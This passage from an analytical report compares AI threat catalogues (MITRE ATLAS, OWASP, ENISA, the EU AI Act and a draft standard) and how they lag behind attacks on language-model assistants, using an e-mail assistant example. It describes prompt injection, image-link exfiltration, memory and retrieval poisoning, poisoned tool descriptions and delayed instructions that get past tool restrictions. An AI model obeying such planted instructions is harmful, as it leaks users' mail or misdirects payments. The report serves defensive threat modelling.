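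The result was six threats and seven sub-threats. The six threats are evasion, poisoning, "oracle" attacks (learning about a model by sending it chosen inputs), disclosure of the model or its data, compromise of components, and failure of the application. Prompt injection isn't among them, but it was not publicly demonstrated until 265 days later.

The list causes problems when applied to later systems, as it would have if an analyst had used it in 2023 to assess a customer-service chatbot. The closest heading is evasion, but ENISA defines it by small changes to an input, so it covers an instruction hidden in an e-mail no better than NIST's 2023 draft did. ENISA recommends adding adversarial examples to the training data, which a company renting somebody else's model usually can't do. Its advice to give each person only the access they need is good, but the agency applied it to people's access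 to the model and its data. A hijacked assistant also needs limits on what it can do for the user it is serving.

The broader headings applied better to later attacks. "Compromise of ML application components", illustrated by an open-source library that an attacker has tampered with, was published more than three years before Invariant Labs' notice on poisoned tools, yet it covers malicious code in an agent's tool.

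ENISA wrote that it might update the report from time to time, but its page for the report gives only the original publication date. Readers have to notice for themselves that the list predates prompt injection.

### Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act

Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make them resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. It also lists what technical measures should address "where appropriate": data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples or model evasion, confidentiality attacks, and model flaws.

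By the time the EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, researchers had demonstrated eight of the nine attack classes compared earlier, all except poisoned tools. ATLAS, OWASP and NIST all had entries for both direct and indirect prompt injection. The Act names neither, but catalogue lag can't explain this, since the catalogues already had both and legislators wrote their own list of attacks. The European Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021, before anyone had demonstrated prompt injection, so the list may partly reflect what people worried about then.

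The law still covers at least some prompt injection, even though its list leaves it out. A stranger who plants instructions in a web page is a third party trying to alter a system's outputs, so the general duty covers indirect injection. Direct injection is harder to classify, because the attacker may be a legitimate user. It could still count as an input "designed to cause the model to make a mistake", although a model that follows a hostile instruction is doing what its developer trained it to do.

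In practice, the accompanying technical standard may matter more than the wording of the Act. Once the Commission has recognised a harmonised standard, a company that follows it can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement. The draft standard for Article 15(5), *Artificial intelligence* (2026, prEN 18282) from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, adds prompt injection. It defines the direct and indirect forms separately and explains that indirect instructions arrive through documents, web content or retrieved information. CEN submitted the draft for public comment on 7 May 2026, 1,340 days after the first public demonstration of the direct attack.

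However, a definition doesn't oblige anyone to act, and the draft devotes little space to the newer attacks. Its contents page, published by the German standards body DIN as *Artificial intelligence* (2026), shows how the committee divided the clause on measures.

| Threat | How the draft divides the measures |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Prevent, detect, respond, resolve, control |
| Model poisoning | Prevent, detect, respond, resolve, control |
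| Adversarial attacks or model evasion | Prevent, detect, respond, resolve, control |
| Confidentiality attacks | Prevent, detect, respond, resolve, control |
| Model flaws | Prevent, detect, respond, resolve, control |
| Threats related to generative AI models | One undivided clause |

The clause on generative AI takes up less than a page, since the next clause starts on the same page. The first five rows follow the Act's list exactly. That is understandable, since the committee's job was to support that article of the Act, but it means the law's older list shapes the standard.

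Some definitions in the CEN and CENELEC draft go further than the Act. The draft extends data poisoning to data a system retrieves while running, which would cover poisoned documents in a company database. It also counts extracting a developer's hidden instructions as a confidentiality attack. But its scope statement still describes data poisoning as manipulation of the training dataset, so a company could read the draft as either including or excluding retrieved data.

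The draft is not yet a European Standard and may change. DIN accepted comments on it until 15 July 2026. ETSI, another European standards body, named indirect prompt injection earlier, in its April 2025 specification TS 104 223, according to Help Net Security's *13 core principles to strengthen AI cybersecurity* (2025). Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* reports that the later ETSI standard EN 304 223 also includes the attack. Neither ETSI document is the standard being written for Article 15(5).

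### A medical chatbot, June 2024

In *Threat Modelling and Risk Analysis for Large Language Model (LLM)-Powered Applications*, Tete (2024) analysed LLM-Doctor, a custom-built application that ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The method combined three established tools. STRIDE sorts threats into six types, such as tampering and information disclosure. DREAD scores each threat on factors such as the damage it could do and how easily an attacker could exploit it. Shostack's four questions run from "What are we working on?" to "Did we do a good job?"

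Tete's catalogue lists six attacks: data poisoning, prompt injection, SQL injection, jailbreaking, compositional injection (a harmful instruction inside a harmless-looking one) and insecure output handling. For the last, Tete cites OWASP's 2023 list, where it ranked second. The same list included insecure plugins and excessive agency, which Tete leaves out. Since OWASP had already listed both, the omission reflects Tete's choice of scope rather than a delay in cataloguing. That choice may have been sensible if the chatbot only answered questions.

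Retrieval poisoning is also missing. The *PoisonedRAG* preprint had come out four months earlier, but neither OWASP's list nor ATLAS had an entry for the attack yet. This is catalogue lag, though the omission would have mattered only if LLM-Doctor retrieved information from a collection that outsiders could add to.

As a countermeasure, Tete suggested putting user data between markers, such as triple quotation marks, and wrote that this forces the model to treat it strictly as data. A programmer had got round a very similar defence within days of the first publicity for prompt injection in September 2022. Markers may still stop crude attempts, but they can't guarantee that the model will treat the text as data. An analyst whose list includes the right attack can still rely on a safeguard that has already failed, so a catalogue entry should record which defences attackers have beaten as well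 as which ones might help.

### Analyses that used an old edition

*ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) proposed a tool that uses a language model to write threat models for other applications built on language models. The paper, dated April 2025, takes its threats from ATLAS and OWASP without specifying the editions. Its OWASP headings include "Insecure Plugin Design" and "Overreliance", which belong to the 2023 list. OWASP had replaced that list five months before the paper appeared. The new list included poisoned retrieval databases under "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses", a heading missing from the paper because it used the old edition.

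The ATLAS edition is harder to identify. Jedrzejewski and colleagues counted 58 techniques, six of them specific to language models, and their table includes "LLM Prompt Self-Replication" but not "RAG Poisoning". MITRE's later file lists 12 March 2025 as the creation date for both entries. If the researchers copied all the language-model entries, they used an edition from before March 2025, probably the October 2024 one. This would support the earlier suspicion that MITRE published the self-replication entry about five months before its recorded creation date.

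The table also omits poisoned memory, because MITRE added an entry for it only in September 2025, more than two years after the first demonstration. Analysts did have a hint that attacks could persist, since the table puts prompt injection under several of MITRE's tactics, including Persistence. By version 5.1.0, MITRE had moved prompt injection to Execution and created separate entries for the attacks that persist.

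The proposed tool would itself be open to retrieval poisoning. It writes new threat models using passages retrieved from a database of old threat models, design documents and data from running systems, so anyone able to add a misleading document could influence its conclusions. The researchers discuss data quality, differences in terminology and documents too long for the model, but not planted documents.

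They also asked ChatGPT to model a simple application without giving it any documents. It still referred to OWASP's list and to ATLAS, but the edition it used depends on its training data. A reader of the output can't tell which edition that was or whether the model reproduced it correctly.

Other papers have used much older lists. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (October 2026) classifies threats by OWASP's 2023 list, although OWASP had since published the 2025 list and, in August 2026, the 2026 one. The paper still includes "Insecure Plugin Design", which OWASP dropped in November 2024. The old list probably did less harm than this suggests, because the paper also has a separate taxonomy of 17 threat types. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (March 2026), a risk assessment framework, cites both the 2023 and 2025 lists.

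*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (December 2025) counts 52 ATLAS techniques and 39 sub-techniques but gives no version number. Version 5.0.0, released three months earlier, had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques. The study therefore almost certainly used an edition without the new entries on agents, even though recency was one of its criteria for choosing sources. Its collection of real incidents also stopped in 2024.

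### A snapshot fixed in advance

In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) stated that they used ATLAS 5.1.1, dated 26 November 2025. They assessed five open-source projects, including KServe and vLLM, which companies use to run models and answer requests. They wanted others to be able to repeat the assessment and get the same result.

An assessor reads particular files in each project and gives each security control a score s from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). The researchers link these controls to the countermeasures that MITRE lists for each technique. Some controls are mandatory (set A), while others can substitute for one another (set B). The strength of a countermeasure m is

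μ(m) = min(lowest s in A, highest s in B)

If any essential countermeasure has a strength of zero, the technique gets the highest feasibility score, F = 3. The researchers multiply F by an impact score I, which they fixed at 2 for every technique, and sum the results. With 54 techniques, the worst possible total is 54 × 3 × 2 = 324, and an example application called cassava-example scored 324.

A technique missing from the snapshot adds nothing to the total, just like a technique the project has fully defended against. KServe's total fell from 198 to 184 when the researchers assumed the strongest score for eight controls. If a newer edition of ATLAS had added three relevant techniques against which KServe had no defence, the total would have risen by 18, more than cancelling the improvement. The researchers also used 302 computer checks to prove that their scoring rules behave consistently,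 for example that a stronger control never raises a technique's feasibility. All the checks passed, but they don't test whether the list of techniques is complete.

The snapshot has no entry for poisoned tools, which MITRE catalogued four months later. The omission was due to catalogue lag when the snapshot was taken, but by the time the paper came out in October 2026, it was due to the use of an old edition. The researchers can't have finished collecting evidence before 20 January 2026, the date of their vLLM copy, so much of the delay may have been the time it normally takes to write and publish a study. The omission probably made little difference, because the projects mostly run or train models and don't choose tools themselves.

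Their scope rule removed far more techniques. Huang and colleagues kept a technique only if MITRE listed a countermeasure that they could link to one of 15 controls visible in a public code repository. Vectra AI counted 84 techniques in ATLAS that November, so the rule excluded at least 30 if the count is right. The researchers acknowledge this and explain that they could not judge the others without guessing. But if MITRE publishes a new technique before working out any countermeasures, as it did for parts of the OpenClaw attack, the rule excludes that technique even when the analyst uses the latest edition.

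Using a fixed edition of the catalogue is still good practice, because totals calculated with 54 and 80 techniques can't be compared. The researchers record the edition in a versioned file so that others can rerun the assessment with a newer one. Of the analyses discussed here, theirs is the easiest to check for omissions.

### Omissions and their causes

| Document and list | Known attack left out | Reason | Later addition |
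|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, own list | Direct and indirect prompt injection | Legislators' wording, with catalogue entries available | Both defined in the 2026 draft standard |
| Tete, OWASP 2023 | Misused tools | Scope | Already in the list |
| Tete, OWASP 2023 | Retrieval poisoning | Catalogue lag | OWASP, November 2024 |
| Jedrzejewski and colleagues, OWASP 2023 | Retrieval poisoning | Old edition | Already in the 2025 edition |
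| Jedrzejewski and colleagues, ATLAS (probably October 2024) | Poisoned memory | Catalogue lag | ATLAS, September 2025 |
| Huang and colleagues, ATLAS 5.1.1 | Poisoned tools | Catalogue lag, then an old edition | ATLAS, March 2026 |

No known incident traces to these omissions, but that is weak reassurance because most of the documents had little chance to cause harm. LLM-Doctor was a case study, the threat-modelling tool was a prototype, and Huang and colleagues assessed frozen copies of public code. Companies may have relied on ENISA's report or the Act's list when choosing safeguards, but they seldom publish their internal risk analyses, so outsiders can't tell what those analyses missed.

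### Analyses that started from the system

Some authors noticed gaps in the catalogues and tried to fill them. *InjectLab* (2025) criticizes ATLAS for lacking fine-grained coverage of threats to the language interface, such as overriding a model's assigned identity, although ATLAS had general entries for jailbreaks and prompt injection by then. *Securing AI Systems*, a June 2025 guide, maps its attacks to NIST's March 2025 edition and to ATLAS, and adds more recent findings.

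An analyst can also start without a list of attacks. Safety engineers often use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find accidents that can happen even when every component works as designed.

1. The analyst names the losses to avoid and the hazardous states that could lead to them.
2. The analyst draws a diagram showing which parts of the system control which others.
3. For each control action, the analyst asks what happens if it is missing, wrong, badly timed, or lasts too long or too short a time.
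4. Each dangerous answer becomes a constraint that the design must satisfy.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies this method to a tool that itself uses a language model to carry out STPA. One hazard it identifies is a tampered description that steers the analysis. If someone deleted a valve from an engineer's description of a plant, the tool would report no hazards involving that valve. MITRE's definition of indirect prompt injection doesn't fit this attack because it requires planted prompts, and the attacker hasn't written any instructions. "RAG Poisoning" doesn't fit well either, because the description reaches the model directly rather than through a database search. The analysis found this attack by following a piece of text from its source to the decision that depended on it.

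The other hazards it reports include an unlogged call to the model and a report e-mailed with unresolved validation errors. Neither needs an attacker, so even an up-to-date threat catalogue would not list them.

In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) wrote an 86-chapter description of multi-agent systems and had a generative AI model look for threats at each component and connection. A specialist reviewed the roughly 1,700 candidates, and the final list has 193 items. They then scored 16 security frameworks, including ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy, against that list. Five items had no coverage in any of the 16.

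One of the 193 concerns agent systems that ask a person to approve a risky action but go ahead if nobody answers in time. An attacker can submit a request on Friday evening with a two-hour limit, and the system will carry it out long before anyone looks on Monday. An analyst can find this problem just by asking what the approval step does when no answer arrives.

The coverage scores deserve less weight than the examples. Nguyen and colleagues told the model to explain how each threat differed from those already documented for single agents, in NIST's taxonomy among others. This filtered out much of what the frameworks cover, so low scores were likely. The best framework, from OWASP's project on agents, scored 65.3%. The scale seems to run from 1 to 3, judging by the averages, and if the percentage is the average divided by 3, a framework that covered nothing would still get 33%. Also, only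 one specialist did the initial review.

Reasoning from the system still requires some basic knowledge of attacks. An analyst in 2021 could have drawn an arrow from a web page to a language model and seen nothing wrong with it, because few people realised that the model might follow instructions on the page. An analyst who knows this can learn a good deal from the diagram without a catalogue. Jedrzejewski and colleagues start their method with a diagram of data flows and only then turn to ATLAS and OWASP. Such a diagram shows a company's document database as a store with arrows leading in and out. Asking who can write to it would have led them to retrieval poisoning, even with the 2023 list.

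## One e-mail assistant analysed against five catalogue versions

Suppose an analyst checked a company's staff e-mail assistant for seven kinds of attack, using ATLAS as the only checklist. ATLAS would have had named entries for none of the seven in April 2023, two in October 2023, five in April 2025, six in November 2025 and all seven in July 2026. Useful safeguards came later than the entries. For example, ATLAS may have listed prompt injection for up to 504 days before MITRE linked any countermeasure to it.

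### The assistant and the seven scenarios

The assistant runs on a rented language model. It reads the user's mail, searches company documents, remembers preferences between conversations, and sends messages through tools that other companies publish. It can't make payments, but the accounts staff ask it for suppliers' bank details before they transfer money.

The company wants to avoid three losses: an outsider obtaining its mail, a payment to the wrong account, and harmful content going out in its name. The analyst considers seven scenarios.

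1. An employee overrides the developer's instructions and has the assistant write abusive messages.
2. An incoming e-mail contains instructions, which the assistant follows.
3. The assistant's answer includes an image link that carries mail to an outsider's server.
4. A poisoned document gives false bank details for a supplier.
5. The assistant saves a planted instruction in its memory and obeys it in later conversations.
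6. A hostile message makes the assistant copy it into replies, which other people's assistants then read.
7. The description of a tool contains hidden instructions.

On each date, the analyst checks the assistant against every entry in the current edition of ATLAS and adopts the countermeasures that MITRE links to the entries that apply. The analyst consults nothing else and the assistant stays the same throughout, so any difference between the five results comes from the catalogue. Using the same assistant is unrealistic for April 2023, when ChatGPT's plugins were new.

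### What each edition listed

| Scenario | April 2023 | October 2023 | April 2025 | November 2025 (5.1.0) | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User overrides instructions | Absent | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Incoming e-mail does so | Absent | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Image link leaks mail | Absent | Umbrella | Named | Named | Named |
| Poisoned document misdirects a payment | Absent | Umbrella, if the document contains instructions | Named | Named | Named |
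| Memory keeps the instruction | Absent | Umbrella | Umbrella | Named | Named |
| Message spreads to other assistants | Absent | Umbrella | Named | Named | Named |
| Tool description carries instructions | Absent | Umbrella | Umbrella | Umbrella | Named |

Most of the gaps in the April 2023 column exist because researchers had publicly demonstrated only the first three scenarios by the end of that month.

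Two cells in that column depend on judgement. Since May 2021, ATLAS has had an entry called "Manual Modification", in which an attacker alters an input by hand, through trial and error, until it works. An analyst who read the entry broadly might have filed a hostile e-mail there. "AI Supply Chain Compromise", also from May 2021, could cover a hostile tool, but its examples are hardware, software frameworks, data and models. Counting either as an umbrella entry would change the label in the table without giving the analyst a suitable safeguard.

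The fourth row changed the most in substance. In October 2023, a document with false bank details and no instructions matched no entry. By April 2025, ATLAS had "Retrieval Content Crafting", which covers content that misleads a user without prompt injection. In the July 2026 edition, MITRE also mentions instructions inside images, screenshots and invoices, which is relevant to an accounts department.

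### How reliable the reconstruction is

The first four columns of the table rely mainly on the dates in the file for version 5.1.0. An entry counts as present if MITRE had created it by that column's date, and the file's wording can be used if MITRE had not modified the entry since. MITRE left "Direct", "Indirect" and "LLM Data Leakage" unchanged from 25 October 2023 until at least version 5.1.0, so their wording can be used from that date. The July 2026 file is unsuitable because nearly all its entries share one modification date, including "Direct", whose wording is identical in both files.

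Creation dates can differ from publication dates by months, but the five editions are far enough apart that most such differences would not change a cell. The cell for the image link comes closest to changing. MITRE created that entry on 15 April 2025, so an analyst working in the first week of April would have had the March edition, which covered the image link only under an umbrella entry.

The ATLAS 5.1.0 file contains 84 techniques, the same number that Vectra AI reports. Of these, 75 have creation dates up to 30 September 2025, but MITRE's release notes for that month give a total of 66. The notes also list seven new techniques. Subtracting these from 75 leaves 68, which is close to 66, so MITRE may have left the additions out of its total. If so, ATLAS gained nine techniques between September and November 2025, not the 18 that the published totals imply.

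Deleted entries are a bigger problem because they leave no text behind. Twelve numbers between AML.T0000 and AML.T0095 are missing from the 5.1.0 file. MITRE may have never used those numbers, dropped the entries, or merged them, as it apparently did later with "Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool". An analyst in April 2023 may therefore have seen entries that the table omits. Probably none of them covered prompt injection, because MITRE is unlikely to have removed such an entry without replacing it.

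Names are also unreliable for matching entries between versions. CIRCL has a copy of an older list in which AML.T0001 is "Search for Publicly Available Adversarial Vulnerability Analysis", but MITRE now calls it "Search Open AI Vulnerability Analysis". Matching by number avoids this problem.

The links between attacks and countermeasures are undated. The next table assumes that each countermeasure had its present links from the start, which probably makes the older editions look better than they were.

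### Safeguards and remaining gaps

| Edition | Safeguards the analyst would choose | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Adversarial training, cleaning of inputs, limits on queries, detection of unusual queries | All seven scenarios |
| October 2023 | None linked to the new entries | The analyst knows the threat but must invent the defence |
| April 2025 | Filters, standing instructions to the model, safety training, logs | Nothing limits what a hijacked assistant can do |
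| November 2025 | Narrow permissions, human approval, fewer tools when untrusted text is present, protected memory | False bank details, image links, tool descriptions |
| July 2026 | The same, plus checks on each tool's description, code and replies | False bank details that a person acts on |

The safeguards of April 2023 were designed for a different kind of attacker from the one in the second scenario. MITRE recommends blocking queries that look abnormal or come from suspicious internet addresses, but here the query is an ordinary request to summarise the morning's mail, sent from an employee's own computer. Limiting the number of queries doesn't help either, because the attack needs only one.

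In October 2023 the analyst would have known much more than in April, but could have done little more with ATLAS alone. The October edition had the same 19 countermeasures as the April one, and in the 5.1.0 file MITRE links none of them to prompt injection, jailbreaks, leaked data or misused plugins. The first countermeasures with such links have the creation date 12 March 2025, which gives the delay of 504 days. The real delay may have been shorter, because other entries with that creation date had already appeared by September 2024. An analyst who also had OWASP's list, which gives advice on permissions and human approval, would have been much better off.

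Each countermeasure linked to prompt injection in April 2025 either depends on the model or a filter recognising hostile text, or records what happened. The company could filter incoming mail and tell the assistant to refuse unsafe requests. If a well-worded e-mail got past both, the assistant could still send messages with all its usual permissions. A log would help the company investigate afterwards.

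MITRE created six more countermeasures on 29 October 2025, and most of them limit the damage without requiring anyone to spot the attack. Under these measures, the assistant gets no more access than the employee it works for, and a person approves its actions. Requiring approval for outgoing mail would interrupt the self-copying message if employees read the drafts before approving them, although MITRE did not link any countermeasure to that attack.

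One of the six, MITRE's recommendation to restrict tools whenever untrusted text is in the context window, would be hard to apply to this assistant. Incoming mail is untrusted text, so the restriction would apply in almost every conversation, and employees would soon approve messages out of habit. MITRE suggests reserving the strictest approval for the most consequential actions, which here might mean sending messages to new recipients or with attachments.

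The same edition describes a way around this restriction in an entry called "Delay Execution of LLM Instructions". The entry was created six days after the countermeasure and covers the delayed instructions that Rehberger used against Gemini. MITRE linked no countermeasure to it. An analyst who chose the restriction without reading this entry would have overestimated the protection. A better rule would keep the restriction in force until the untrusted text is gone from both the conversation and memory.

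None of this prevents the payment scenario. The assistant doesn't call a tool when it answers a question about bank details, so there is no action to approve, and the employee who makes the transfer believes the answer. The best safeguard is an old fraud-prevention practice in which accounts staff take bank details only from the payment system and confirm any change by phoning a number they already have. An analyst who started from the loss would think of this, but one who worked only from the links between attacks and countermeasures might not.

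For tool descriptions, the supply-chain entries would have led the analyst to code signing, which confirms who published a tool but not what instructions its description contains. The later entry in MITRE's catalogue of defences, *AI Agent Tool Poisoning*, describes the attack as compromising benign tools already in the agent's environment. Read strictly, this leaves out a tool that was hostile from the day the company connected it. The July 2026 edition of ATLAS covers such tools in a separate entry on definitions and instructions.

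### Recording and renewing a snapshot

The example supports a procedure that a small team could follow.

1. **Keep the file.** The analyst records the edition and its date and saves a copy of the data file, because MITRE may later merge or reword entries. In the July 2026 file, the edition is "2026.07". The number 6.0.0 at the top is the version of the file format, and an analyst could easily record it by mistake.
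2. **Record a result for each scenario.** This includes the entry's number, whether it is named, umbrella or absent, the safeguard, the latest test and its date. If the analyst rules an attack out, the reason goes in too, so that a later reader can distinguish a decision from an oversight.
3. **Compare each new edition with the saved one.** The comparison matches entries by number and looks at their text, not their modification dates.
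4. **Start with the umbrella rows.** A new named entry for a scenario that had only an umbrella entry is a reason to reopen it, even if the analyst marked it as resolved.
5. **Reopen the analysis between editions** when one of the triggers in the table below occurs.

The third step needs the full text because MITRE sometimes changes what an entry covers without changing its number. In version 5.1.0, "LLM Prompt Obfuscation" concerned hiding text from the user. The July 2026 edition of ATLAS also covers hiding text from automated filters, for example by encoding it, so the company would have to retest the filter on its incoming mail. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* has changed too. An older wording, also in the catalogue of defences, covers malicious content on the victim's own system. The July 2026 edition adds databases that third parties run.

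Removed entries can also return. In October 2026, MITRE restored an ATT&CK technique for mobile phones that had last appeared in version 11, nine versions earlier. A team that had deleted its notes on that technique would have to analyse it again.

MITRE publishes a file of changes for each ATT&CK release, even for the minor update from version 20.0 to 20.1. For ATLAS, a team can compare two data files with an ordinary script. MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems*, the project's page on the code-sharing site GitHub, includes a copy of ATT&CK Sync, which helps organisations bring ATT&CK updates into their own systems and could serve as a model for ATLAS.

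| Trigger | Example | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool or an update to an existing one | The publisher of the e-mail tool changes its description | The tool's description, code and permissions |
| A new source of text | The assistant starts reading calendar invitations | Planted instructions, poisoned documents |
| A new model or a longer context window | The supplier replaces the model | Filters, and jailbreak tests with prompts near the new length limit |
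| A change in approval | The company lets the assistant send internal mail unchecked | Self-copying messages, leaks |
| More people sharing the assistant | It joins a group chat | Whether one person's message affects answers to others |
| A new public demonstration | Researchers poison the memory of another product | The matching scenario, whatever the catalogue's status |

Tool updates should be a trigger because of rug pulls, in which an update turns a trusted tool malicious. PromptRiskDB's *Threat intelligence atlas* reproduces a case in which an e-mail tool had reached more than 1,000 weekly downloads before its publisher released an update that secretly copied every message to the publisher. The analyst would have to add an eighth scenario for this attack, because none of the existing seven covers an attack that works without anyone giving the model an instruction.

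The last trigger would have saved the most time. An analyst who reopened the memory scenario when Rehberger attacked ChatGPT's memory in May 2024 would have been 16 months ahead of MITRE's named entry. For poisoned tool descriptions, the lead would have been about 11 months. This trigger also takes the most work, because someone has to read the research regularly and decide which demonstrations matter.

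### How much work this takes

Nobody seems to have measured how long such an analysis takes, so the times here are guesses. Version 5.1.0 of the catalogue has 140 entries (84 techniques and 56 sub-techniques). If the analyst needs three minutes to read each entry and decide whether it applies, the first pass takes seven hours. If 40 entries apply and each takes half an hour to assess, that adds 20 hours. The first analysis then takes about 27 hours, or three and a half working days, before any testing.

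Updates are smaller but more frequent, given the monthly releases that Cunningham and Dotter reported. ATLAS gained about three techniques a month between November 2025 and May 2026. If there were also three new sub-techniques and three important wording changes a month, the analyst would have nine entries to consider. At 15 minutes each, that is two and a quarter hours a month, or 27 hours a year. Keeping the analysis current for a year would take about as long as the first analysis did.

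The monthly average does not show large batches, such as the 15 entries of September 2025, most of which would apply to this assistant. A team with little time could handle the umbrella rows and the new agent entries immediately and leave the rest for a quarterly review.

MITRE's labels for type of system are not yet reliable enough to use for shortening the list. As of July 2026, MITRE labels each entry as applying to predictive AI, generative AI, agentic AI or ordinary company systems. "Drive-by Compromise", which covers an agent reading a hostile web page, has only the label for company systems. "Web Session Cookie", which mentions stolen access to chat histories and agents' control panels, has only the label for predictive AI. An analyst who kept only the generative and agentic entries would miss both.

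### What the procedure still misses

The procedure can't catch an attack that nobody has published, and it catches an unlisted one only if a trigger happens to lead to it. For example, the trigger for a longer context window would prompt the right test for many-shot jailbreaking, but only because somebody had already learned from the research to include prompt length in the trigger.

The company can't see some of the changes that affect its assistant. When a publisher runs a tool on its own server, the company has no fixed copy to review, and the publisher can alter the code without announcing an update. The software that connects the assistant to the tool could save the tool's description and stop if the text changes, but it could not detect a code change that left the description the same. The supplier of the rented model may also update it without notice, so the company should run a small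 set of tests on a schedule as well as after known changes.

Checking entries one at a time can also miss an attack that combines several of them. Suppose the company restricts image links to approved addresses, requires approval for outgoing mail and asks the user to confirm each new memory. An attacker's e-mail might persuade an employee to approve a harmless-looking memory, which later changes the wording of a message that the same employee approves without reading closely. The analyst would have recorded a safeguard for every step, but could only learn whether the safeguards work together by testing the whole sequence.

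The procedure also does not cover losses that occur without an attacker. For example, the assistant might send a confidential message to the wrong person because two employees have similar names. Confirming the recipient before sending would protect against this mistake and several of the attacks.
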